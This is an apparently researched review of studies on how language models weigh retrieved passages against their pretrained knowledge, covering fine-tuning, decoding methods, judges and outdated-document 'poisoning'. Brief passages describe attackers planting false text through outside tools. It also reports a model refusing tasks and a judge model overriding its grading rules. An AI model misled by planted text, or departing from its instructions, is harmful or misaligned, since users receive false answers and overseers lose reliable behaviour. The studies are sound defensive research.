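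Longpre and colleagues trained their T5 models with only one passage per question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) examined a system trained with several passages at once, and it relied on memorised answers in less than 3.6% of cases on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. So some of the reliance on memorised answers that Longpre and colleagues measured came from how they had trained the models.

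### When search finds the wrong passage

Training on passages with swapped names teaches a model to follow a passage, but not when to ignore one. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B randomly chosen passages, and its accuracy fell by more than 10 points on average across five question sets. Even Google's top search result lowered accuracy on two of the five. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital* without a passage, but answered incorrectly when given one about an actor named Jason who played someone else.

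The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a filter, a small model that judged whether the passage entailed the answer. If it didn't, the system used Llama's answer without the passage. This prevented the harm but discarded some useful passages. The researchers examined cases where the filter had rejected a helpful passage, and in about half of them the filter had misjudged entailment. In at least a third of the rest, Llama's answer was correct although the passage didn't entail it, perhaps because the model had combined the passage with its own knowledge. KAFT's definition of relevance has the same weakness. It counts such passages as irrelevant, so KAFT trains the model to disregard them.

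The second remedy was to fine-tune Llama on 1,000 questions, whereas KAFT had used over 200,000 examples. Each question came with the best search result, a low-ranked one or a random passage. When given random passages, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one trained and tested without any passages. When given Google's top result, it answered 45.7% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with at most 42.4% for the much larger Llama-2-70B without this training.

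Yoran and colleagues trained the model to give the correct answer even when the passage was random, the practice that Li and colleagues blamed for making models ignore their context. The two results are compatible. Yoran and colleagues kept only questions that a version of GPT-3 could answer without a passage, so Llama could probably answer many of them without one too. They also measured accuracy, and a model can be accurate without following passages that contradict its own answers.

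### Instruction tuning can push either way

Most assistants learn to use passages during general instruction tuning, when a model trains on a broad mixture of requests and good replies. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models throughout this process. Llama-2-7B's follow rate rose from 30% to 60% early on, then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred when the task was to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Telling the model to put the context first did not prevent the decline.

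Goyal and colleagues attribute the pattern to the mix of training examples. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model has to read it to find out what Emmy played, but if the passage is about Einstein, the model can also answer from memory. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them makes it rely more on the passage. Once it can handle those, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples like Einstein's, where pretrained knowledge also helps, and the model shifts back towards that knowledge. Reliance on the passage declined even when every training example depended on its context. Adding counterfactual passages helped only on tasks similar to the added ones, though later systems still use them, including the one in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025).

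Two studies measured follow rates before and after instruction tuning and got opposite results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, tested two models tuned on Tulu, one of the instruction sets Goyal and colleagues had used. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three newer models with the instruction-tuned versions their developers had released.

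| Model | Study | False information | Before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-6.9B | Kim | In the context | 5% | 78% |
| Olmo-7B | Kim | In the context | 39% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pandere | One sentence | 68% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pandere | Coherent passage | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Pandere | One sentence | 65% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Pandere | Coherent passage | 100% | 88% |
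| Gemma-3-4B | Pandere | One sentence | 87% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Pandere | Coherent passage | 100% | 99% |

The difference may arise partly because the result depends on when tuning stops, as the rise and fall in Llama-2-7B suggests. Pythia also started at 5% and could hardly go lower. The developers' own tuning may have included quite different data, and the two studies used different prompts. "Instruction tuning" covers too many kinds of training to have one effect on follow rates. Pandere and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, so tuning seems to have changed the strength of existing components more than it built new ones.

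Developers can change the makeup of the tuning data. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at using information in the user's message. Requests that depend on such information were rare in all three instruction sets they examined, and marking these requests with a special indicator during training improved results on tasks that need the context.

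Training too narrowly on passages can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the chatbot Vicuna-7B on passage-based tasks made it more faithful to its context but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The fine-tuned model gave shorter answers, but its scores also fell when the researchers compared only answers of similar length.

A model can also become too dependent on helpful passages. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology, with eight documents per question. They varied whether none, four or all eight of the documents came from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from the field later did better when given documents that supported the right answer. But they did worse without documents,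 and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. Training with useful documents apparently led the models to store less of the knowledge in their weights. KAFT's examples without a passage should reduce the loss of accuracy without documents, but its counterfactual passages train the model to follow text that contradicts its pretrained knowledge, which is what makes it easy to mislead.

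### Rewarding the right use of a passage

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. CANOE, a 2025 method, rewards faithfulness to the passage. It generates short questions whose answers a program can check against a passage, so no human has to grade them. Knowledgeable-R1, also from 2025, trains the model to balance the passage with its own knowledge. The model attempts questions both with and without the passage, and training rewards correct answers from either source.

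Trying both ways matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026). If a model never gives the answer in the passage, training can't reward that answer. KAFT doesn't have this problem, because fine-tuning supplies the target answer even if the model would never produce it.

### A little inconsistency in the training text

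These methods all adjust a model after pretraining, whereas Kim and colleagues studied which features of the pretraining text lead a model to use both its context and the facts it has learned. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university and subject of study. They then tested whether the models could recall these facts, read facts about new people from the context, and choose between the context and what they had learned when the two conflicted.

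When each document stated a fact only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to read them from the context. When each document described a person twice in different words, the models learned to do both, because they could now predict the second description by looking back at the first. But when the context conflicted with a fact from training, these models always followed the context, even if they had learned the fact well. Copying from the context had always given the right answer in training, so training never penalized it.

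The researchers then made some documents inconsistent by changing facts in the first description but not the second. Changing 1% was enough to shift the models towards their own knowledge late in training. Copying was then right at most 99% of the time, so models did better to recall a fact once they could do so more reliably than that. However, they needed the context so little that they became bad at using it, and by the end of training they could read only 31.5% of facts about new people from it.

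Making some people appear much more often than others, as in real text, solved the problem. The model still needed the context for rarely mentioned people, and its accuracy on new people rose to 84.0%. It relied on its own knowledge for the most common people and on the context for the rarest. When the frequencies were uneven but the inconsistency was absent, the models mostly followed the context, regardless of their confidence in a fact.

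| Facts changed in the first description | Reading facts about new people, all equally common | The same, with uneven frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Developers try to remove repetition, errors and uneven coverage from training text, but Kim and colleagues warn that removing too much could harm a model's ability to weigh its sources. Their evidence comes from eight-layer models and artificial text. Pythia also used the context early in training and relied more on memory later, but that doesn't prove that the same features of the text were responsible.

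The result is consistent with the KAFT study, which also found that unreliable context in training makes a model rely more on its weights. Li and colleagues considered this harmful because they wanted the model to follow every relevant passage, while Kim and colleagues wanted it to resist errors about things it knows well. In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues adjusted how much a pretrained model relied on its weights rather than the context by changing only the amount of inconsistency in a small set of additional training data. They suggest using more inconsistency for models that search the open web and less for models that read curated legal or medical databases.

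### Context-aware decoding

Developers can also shift the balance without any training. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs the model twice for each token, once with the passage and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

P(answer) ∝ P(answer | passage, question) · [P(answer | passage, question) / P(answer | question)]^α

The ratio in square brackets is above 1 for answers that the passage makes more likely and below 1 for those it makes less likely. The number α sets how strongly the ratio counts, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that a model considers only two answers to the question about Gilmour and Waters:

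| | Pink Floyd | The Rolling Stones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the passage | 95% | 5% |
| With the passage | 60% | 40% |
| Ratio | 0.63 | 8 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | 30% | 70% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 11% | 89% |

The passage alone doesn't change the model's answer, but it makes "The Rolling Stones" eight times as likely. With α at 0.5, that increase is enough to make it the model's answer. With α at 0, the model behaves as usual, and at −1 it ignores the passage.

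If a passage doesn't change the probabilities, both ratios are 1 and the formula has no effect, as KAFT's rule requires for irrelevant passages. But irrelevant passages often do change the probabilities. If the passage about the wrong actor lowered the right answer from 95% to 60%, the formula would lower it further to 30%. The formula amplifies a passage's effect whether or not the passage entails an answer. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and roughly twice the computation, and Goyal and colleagues report that such methods bring limited gains, especially in instruction-tuned models.

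### A relevant passage can be false

KAFT's rule treats relevant passages as true, but a false passage, such as one that says Gilmour played in the Rolling Stones, can also entail an answer. Whether the rule is good therefore depends on how reliable the passages are compared with the model's own knowledge.

Suppose a passage is right with probability *r* and the model's own answer with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the passage is the one that is right are

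*r*(1 − *m*) : *m*(1 − *r*)

These odds favour the passage only if *r* is greater than *m*. If passages are right 90% of the time, the odds are 13.5 to 1 in favour of the passage on an obscure fact that the model gets right 40% of the time, and 11 to 1 in favour of the model on a famous fact that it gets right 99% of the time. The best policy is then to follow the passage on obscure facts but not on famous ones, as the small models did after training on inconsistent and uneven text.

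KAFT's test of controllability used only questions that all five models could answer without a passage. Following a passage that contradicts the model's answer is most likely to be a mistake on these questions, unless the passage comes from a more reliable source. Li and colleagues had in mind a source of this kind, a list of checked corrections. For other uses, they suggest ranking sources by trustworthiness, some above the model's own knowledge and some below it. The developer would still have to supply the ranking, and even a trustworthy source can be out of date.

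Other researchers want the model to judge each passage for itself. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) calls this goal "situated faithfulness", which means trusting the context when warranted. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) likewise argues that a fixed level of reliance on context is not enough when passages vary in quality.

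Models can already reject some false passages about facts they know well. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), a model quickly stopped accepting altered passages about well-known facts as the errors grew larger. But when it knew little about the subject, it still agreed with the passage more than 70% of the time, however extreme the error. A model with no relevant knowledge can judge a passage only by its source or plausibility, and models often follow false passages that are coherent, which shows how easily good writing can make a falsehood plausible.

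T5 also ignored some absurd passages before anyone trained it to follow them. When Longpre and colleagues made a passage nonsensical by replacing a date or number with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. Under KAFT's rule, the model should follow even these passages if they entail an answer.

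## The same contradiction under different tasks: which source should win

Under KAFT's rule, a relevant passage takes priority over pretrained knowledge regardless of the task. But when the two contradict each other, the right answer depends on whether the user wants a sentence copied from the passage, a question answered from it, or its accuracy checked. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the contradiction fixed and varied the task.

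### Finding out what a model believes

The researchers started from about 13,700 questions that have at least two defensible answers, each with a passage that supports it. For example, one passage says that many people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, and another that many work in fields such as IT and medicine. For each answer, the researchers asked the model in several wordings whether it was correct. They counted an answer as the model's belief only if the model accepted it every time and rejected the competing answer, because a single yes could simply reflect models' tendency to agree with whatever a user suggests.

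This filter kept 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B. Each model was therefore tested on a different set of questions, so comparisons between the models are only rough.

Every question came with three passages: one that supported the model's belief, a plausible contradiction and an implausible one. The plausible contradiction was the existing passage for the rival answer. For the implausible one, GPT-4o rewrote a passage so that it clashed with common knowledge or basic logic. For example, if a model believes that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage that attributes them to the pull of Mars is plausible, while one that attributes them to a dance party is implausible. A language model rated the rewritten passages from 1 to 5, with the original passages as examples of a 5. People checked a sample of the answers but not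 these ratings, so "plausible" here means little more than that the passage wasn't deliberately made implausible.

### Copying, reading, recalling and reporting both

The study tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. When the task was to copy the sentence that answers the question, contradictions lowered scores little, and Mistral-7B even scored higher on implausible passages (85%) than on those consistent with its pretrained knowledge (77%). The other tasks were multiple-choice questions with four options.

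In one task, the model was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its earlier belief, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. The scores measure agreement with the earlier belief, so the drop is a failure to follow the instruction. Because that belief may be false, the passage may have led the model to a better answer in some cases.

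The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, also failed. Under it, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its pretrained knowledge. The paper calls this the largest such loss, but its results include a 46-point loss for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Model and instruction | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | The same, with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
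| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, own knowledge | 63% | 18% | 6% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65% | 29% | 42% | 38% |
| OLMo2-7B, own knowledge | 56% | 12% | 7% | 31% |
| OLMo2-7B, passage only | 57% | 49% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, own knowledge | 77% | 26% | 4% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87% | 70% | 86% | 42% |

The column "with an explanation" shows results after the researchers added a rationale, a short account of why the passage's answer is right. The rationale made models rely more on the passage, which usually helped when they were supposed to use it and always hurt when they were not. Qwen2.5-14B gained 15 points in the first case and lost 22 in the second.

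Length alone might have caused this effect, so Sun and colleagues also repeated the plain passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition helped at least about as much as the explanation on the passage-only task and harmed performance less on the own-knowledge task. When models had to weigh two answers, however, their remaining mistakes favoured the answer that the context stated more often.

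Stricter wording did not solve the problem. When the prompt contained a plausible contradiction, Mistral-7B still answered from its own knowledge 19% of the time if the instruction began with "Try to" and 23% if it used "You MUST". The stricter wording lowered OLMo2-7B's average performance from 45% to 31%.

In the last kind of task, the model had to report both answers. When the contradiction was plausible, the open models selected exactly the right pair of options at most 2.1% of the time. The main score gives partial credit, so a model that always names just one of the two right answers still gets 67%. Given a passage for each answer, GPT-5.2 scored 60% when the contradiction was plausible and 67% when it was implausible, so its scores don't show that it ever reported both.

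### A false sentence about a film's director

Jeripity Venkata varied the task in a simpler way in May 2026, with newer models and a single false sentence. The study took 450 questions from PopQA, a set about people and creative works, and replaced each answer with another of the same type. One prompt states "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" and then asks who directed the film. (It was Gus Trikonis.)

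In the basic version, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered the question, then received a later message with a notice that a new source disagreed, the false sentence, and the question again. In a third version, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

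| Model | Correct without the sentence | Followed the sentence | Followed it after first giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

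Jeripity Venkata interprets these as three "regimes", each with a different main influence on the answer. When a document is considered alone, the main influence is its quality. When the model's own answer is also considered, the main influence is how well the model knows the fact. When the instruction names a source, the instruction outweighs both.

The follow rates need careful interpretation because the models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions without help (first column of results), so the false sentence often replaced a wrong answer or a guess. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out the same weakness in the memorisation ratio. But lack of knowledge explains little of Claude's follow rate. In a version that reminded the model of its earlier answer within the same message, Claude followed the false sentence on 93% of the questions it could answer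 correctly and 95% of those it couldn't. For Llama, the figures were 57% and 83%.

That reminder ("You said...") affected some models much less than a real earlier turn did. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time after the reminder and 84.0% of the time after it had actually given its answer. But only the version with the real turn announces that a new source disagrees, so some of the added resistance may come from that warning instead of from the model's tendency to stick to its answer.

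Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a large effect on all of them, but the last column overstates how well it worked because it leaves out answers that gave neither the false name nor the model's own. Judging from the results for each level of fame, about a third of Claude's answers and half of Gemini's were of this kind. DeepSeek followed the false sentence on 63 of all 100 questions, more often than after it had given its own answer in an earlier turn. The instruction was the strongest influence for most of the models, but apparently not for DeepSeek.

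### Famous facts and implausible names

As in the older open models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, facts about well-known subjects were harder to override. After giving its own answer, Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71.7% of the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 went from 94.6% to 71.0%, and Llama from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini hardly changed. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as its rate on famous facts, but its table assigns that figure to obscure ones.)

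The statistical model behind these results is roughly

odds of following the sentence ∝ (monthly page views)^β

with β between −0.38 and −0.50. For Claude it is −0.39, so ten times as many page views multiply the odds by 0.41. A follow rate of 95% would then fall to about 89%.

Some of the resistance instead came from the absurdity of certain false claims. The program chose the false names at random from answers of the same type, so one claim made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model can reject that without having learned who Paul's father is, but it must have learned when Paul lived. Models have more often learned such facts about famous people, so absurd claims are easiest to detect for the same subjects where the theory predicts resistance. After Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted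 the sentence alone, Llama's fame effect was less than half as strong but still clear. This was a severe test, because Llama had learned the right answer to most of the 60.

### Stubborn or pliable

Jeripity Venkata designed the three regimes to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Longpre and colleagues found that models often stick to what they learned in training, even when a name in the passage has been changed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily give up their answers. The proposed explanation is that swapping a name, as Longpre and colleagues did, leaves an incoherent passage, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written from scratch.

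The best evidence for this comes from Xie and colleagues, who tried both kinds of passage on the same models. They first asked each question without a passage and had the model write out the background to its answer. To make the first kind of passage, they swapped the name in that background. In one example, the edited text made London the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." For the second kind, they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer. They kept a question only if each passage supported its intended answer and the model repeated its original answer after reading its own background text.

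The models mostly kept their answers with the swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but mostly changed them with the fluent passages. Since the models were the same, differences in training can't explain this gap.

The numbers in the reconciliation are less reliable. Jeripity Venkata contrasts models that kept their answers 47% of the time with models that followed the passage 96% of the time. The 96% matches a result for ChatGPT, which kept its own answer 3.7% of the time on one set of questions after reading two contradicting passages. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time and PaLM 2 15.8%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Vicuna-7B kept its answer 44.9% of the time. Results also varied widely for Longpre and colleagues, whose models returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on search questions and up to 75% after training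 on news questions.

The two newer studies support the reconciliation only in part. Jeripity Venkata used only bare sentences and did not compare coherent passages with incoherent ones. Models followed the sentence at least 85% of the time, which fits the reconciliation because a single sentence contains no leftover clues like the Washington Monument. But the result could also mean that newer models defer more to what they read.

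Sun and colleagues varied how plausible the passages were, with mixed results. When the models had to use only the passage, Qwen2.5-14B followed plausible passages much more often than implausible ones (70% and 42%), but Mistral-7B did the reverse (29% and 38%). In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Sun and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how much knowledge the task requires and not on plausibility alone.

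A text can also be coherent but implausible. One fluent passage in the study by Xie and colleagues names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites an official government website. A model that looks for contradictions within the text will accept this passage unless it also compares the claim with its own knowledge.

### When both sides are in the context

Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting each answer. GPT-4 kept its own answer 65% of the time. This fell to 50% when two passages opposed its answer and one supported it. They call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

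Calling this bias may be too harsh. A passage that supports the model's answer is evidence, and if the two passages are equally credible, they cancel out and the model's prior knowledge determines the answer. The effect of passage order is a better sign of bias, because order should not matter. Llama-2-7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last, while GPT-4's rate barely changed.

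The three-regimes paper lists this difference between one passage and two as another contradiction in the literature. It attributes one finding to Augenstein but cites the paper by Xie and colleagues for it, so both findings come from the same study.

It also suggests that models that read many passages rarely fall back on memory, as *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* found, because enough documents outweigh the model's own answer. This can be only part of the explanation, because *Rich Knowledge Sources* also reports that 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory when every passage had been altered, and that models leaned towards the original answer when only some had been.

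### Models as judges

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and decides whether the two answers match. This is a passage-only task, since the grade should not depend on whether the reference agrees with the judge's pretrained knowledge.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model follows the reference answer it is given when that answer contradicts what it knows. For questions from four sets, they replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. Each judge then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. A judge that follows the new reference accepts the first answer and rejects the second, which scores 100%. A judge that grades by its own knowledge does the opposite and scores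 0%, and one that rejects both answers scores 50%.

On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o and from 96.0% to 36.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. In most of the errors, the models rejected answers that plainly matched the new reference. Llama's score is too low for these rejections alone to explain, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that matched the old reference.

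Several results suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the loss. It nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues used a wrong reference that matched the judge's own answer. The loss was greater when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Plausible replacements also did less harm than random ones. On the science questions, GPT-4o lost 22 points with plausible replacements and 49 with random ones.

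Prompting helped only partly. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss with random replacements from 49 to 34 points, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66 points, apparently because reasoning gave it more chances to recall the true answer. Judges trained to reason lost less. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points in its ordinary version and 14 in its reasoning version, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four sets.

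Sun and colleagues had also noticed the problem with GPT-4o, which agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other (0.79 versus 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and the question was whether toothache can be treated at home. The reference answer was yes, and the answer being graded also said yes but repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. This broke the grading rules, but a patient asking about toothache would want the model to reject that advice.

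They suggested that stronger models might be even worse judges, because GPT-5.2 had changed its answers so much in the own-knowledge task. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5's results make their suggestion unlikely. Older or non-reasoning judges are more likely to mark a model wrong for correctly using an updated fact, which would make follow rates look lower than they are.

### When the context should win

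In many tasks, the question is about the text. Someone who asks what happens in a novel, what a contract requires or what would follow if the Earth had two moons wants an answer that accepts what the text says. The same applies to grading against a reference. In these cases, pretrained knowledge can help the model understand the text but should not override it.

Other questions are about the world, and the text is evidence for the answer. One reason to follow the context is that it often has better information than the model's weights, which contain nothing from after the training cutoff and little about private matters, such as a patient's latest test results or a firm's current prices. Following the context also lets users correct a model without retraining it, which was the purpose of KAFT.

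This argument depends on who wrote the text. In May 2024, a search engine with a language model told users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock every day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) recounts that both answers accurately reported what the system had found. The glue came from a joke in a forum and the rocks from a satirical article. The users had asked about food, not about those pages, so the system should have favored common knowledge over the text it found.

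Deliberately planted text is a harder problem than jokes because its author can make it plausible. Xie and colleagues warn that an attacker could take over an outside tool and feed a model false information. In their experiments, ChatGPT changed its answers after reading falsehoods it had written itself. Instructing a model to check unverified sources against its own knowledge might protect it, and the drop to 6–12% for three of the models in the three-regimes study is encouraging. But Jeripity Venkata did not test this instruction against an attacker, and it would also make the model reject true updates.

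In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that models already rely on the context more than they should. When given only irrelevant documents, GPT-4o responded 50% of the time that the answer was unknown. Instructing it to trust itself lowered this to 13%. When a question needed one fact from the document and another from the model's own knowledge, models often tried to answer from the document alone.

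### Why a fixed rule fails

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed preference can be right everywhere. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If a share π of the passages in some application is right, any rule that ignores π has an average score of

score = π · (score with right passages) + (1 − π) · (score with wrong passages)

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining scores 0. If π is the proportion of passages that are right, a model that always follows the passage averages 2π − 1 points per question, which is 0.8 when 90% of the passages are right and −0.4 when 30% are. If the model's own knowledge is right 70% of the time, always answering from memory averages 0.4 in both cases, so following the passage is better in the first case and worse in the second. If no answer has more than an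 even chance of being right, the best choice is to decline.

The size of the disagreement is also not enough to decide which source should win. AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding, amplifies the passage's influence more when the passage changes the model's probabilities more. Pham Van and Tran found that in Llama-3.1-8B this change was about the same size whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. When given false passages on questions it could answer alone, the model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

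Their own system has the model write down what it knows as short notes, estimates how reliable each note is, and then weighs the notes against the passage using a value of π that the operator supplies. With a Qwen3.5 model, it scored 45.3 points per 100 questions overall, against 29.4 for the best existing method. The researchers used the true value of π for these results, but an operator would have to estimate it. The gains also disappeared on questions where the model had no relevant knowledge.

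### Reporting the conflict

A model can also warn the user that the document contradicts its pretrained knowledge. The user, who often knows where the document came from, can then decide which source to trust. The warning matters most when the falsehood is believable, because the user is then least likely to notice it alone.

Models often answer without warning that the prompt contradicts their pretrained knowledge. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on questions that all five could reliably answer without help. With a false document in the prompt, only about a third of their answers to multiple-choice questions mentioned the conflict. Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned it, though some, especially Gemini and Qwen, did so and then followed the document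 anyway. Gemini and the open models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who sees only the answers would miss some of these warnings.

The researchers then put false documents on health, psychology and economics in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating personal notes. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Higher stakes did not consistently change how often models flagged the documents. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse.

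Reporting a conflict also has drawbacks. In fiction or a hypothetical, a note that the premise is false is useless, and people learn to ignore objections if a model raises too many. Luo and colleagues found that models sometimes flagged a conflict in documents based on the correct answer, although some of those documents may have contained other errors. A warning also doesn't settle what an agent should do if it has to act before anyone reads the warning.

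Luo and colleagues ran their tests without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, so a suitable instruction might improve the results. Each developer decides how readily its models report a conflict, and users can change this only by asking in the prompt.

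## Old guidelines and new software documentation: when document and model date from different times

In most conflict experiments, researchers made the documents false by swapping a name or inventing a claim. A genuine document can also become wrong with age. Medical guidelines change, courts overrule precedents and software developers remove functions, but the old pages stay online, where a search system can find them and put them in a model's context. If the model has already learned the newer answer, an outdated page can only make its response worse.

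*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 of these reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. A legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

### One medical reversal

Advice on aspirin is an example of such a reversal, though it may not be among the study's 87 medical items. In April 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommended low-dose aspirin for people aged 50 to 59 with at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. This applied to people who had no raised risk of bleeding, could expect to live another ten years and were willing to take aspirin daily for that long, according to *USPSTF Updates Recommendation on Aspirin to Prevent CVD*, a report by the American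 Academy of Family Physicians. On 26 April 2022, the USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2022) replaced that advice. Under the new advice, people aged 40 to 59 at higher risk should decide with their clinician whether to start aspirin, and people aged 60 or older should not start it to prevent a first heart attack or stroke.

Take a 55-year-old who met all the 2016 conditions. The old answer is to start aspirin, and the current one is to discuss it with a clinician. The experimenter first asks the model without a document. If it gives the current answer, the experimenter asks again with one line added, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2016: start low-dose aspirin." If the model now says to start, the document has turned a right answer into a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues call this poisoning, although nobody has tampered with the document:

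poisoning rate = answers right without the document and wrong with it / answers right without it

The rate excludes questions that the model answered incorrectly without documents, so gaps in the model's knowledge can't inflate it. This matters because models are often out of date on recent changes. Across 12 models, accuracy without documents was 88% to 100% on 33 long-settled medical reversals but 61% to 90% on the recent ones.

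It isn't always clear whether advice has lapsed. Ahmed and colleagues list routine beta-blockers after a heart attack, for patients whose hearts still pump normally, among recommendations that were later withdrawn or narrowed. A trial summary from the American College of Cardiology, *Randomized Evaluation of Decreased Usage of Beta-Blockers After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2024), suggests that these patients may gain no significant cardiac benefit. But *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (January 2026), a trial analysis, states that current guidelines still recommend the drugs regardless of how well the heart pumps. A model that recommends them may therefore be following guidelines that are still in force.

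### How often an old document changes the answer

The most detailed results cover the medical questions and two small models. The researchers varied the label on the outdated document and whether the prompt told the model to follow it:

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, 53 questions | Qwen2.5-7B, 51 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral label, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| Label "most current", no instruction | 34% | 61% |
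| Neutral label, instruction to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| Label "most current", instruction to follow the document | 66% | 76% |

The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. A model that then gives the old answer is obeying the instruction, so the bottom two rows measure obedience as much as judgement. The 30% and 37% in the top row are better evidence of misplaced trust. Ahmed and colleagues write that the "most current" label does not cause the effect, which is true when the prompt contains the instruction. But without the instruction, the false label alone raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%.

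The next table shows poisoning rates in all four fields, with both the label and the instruction:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
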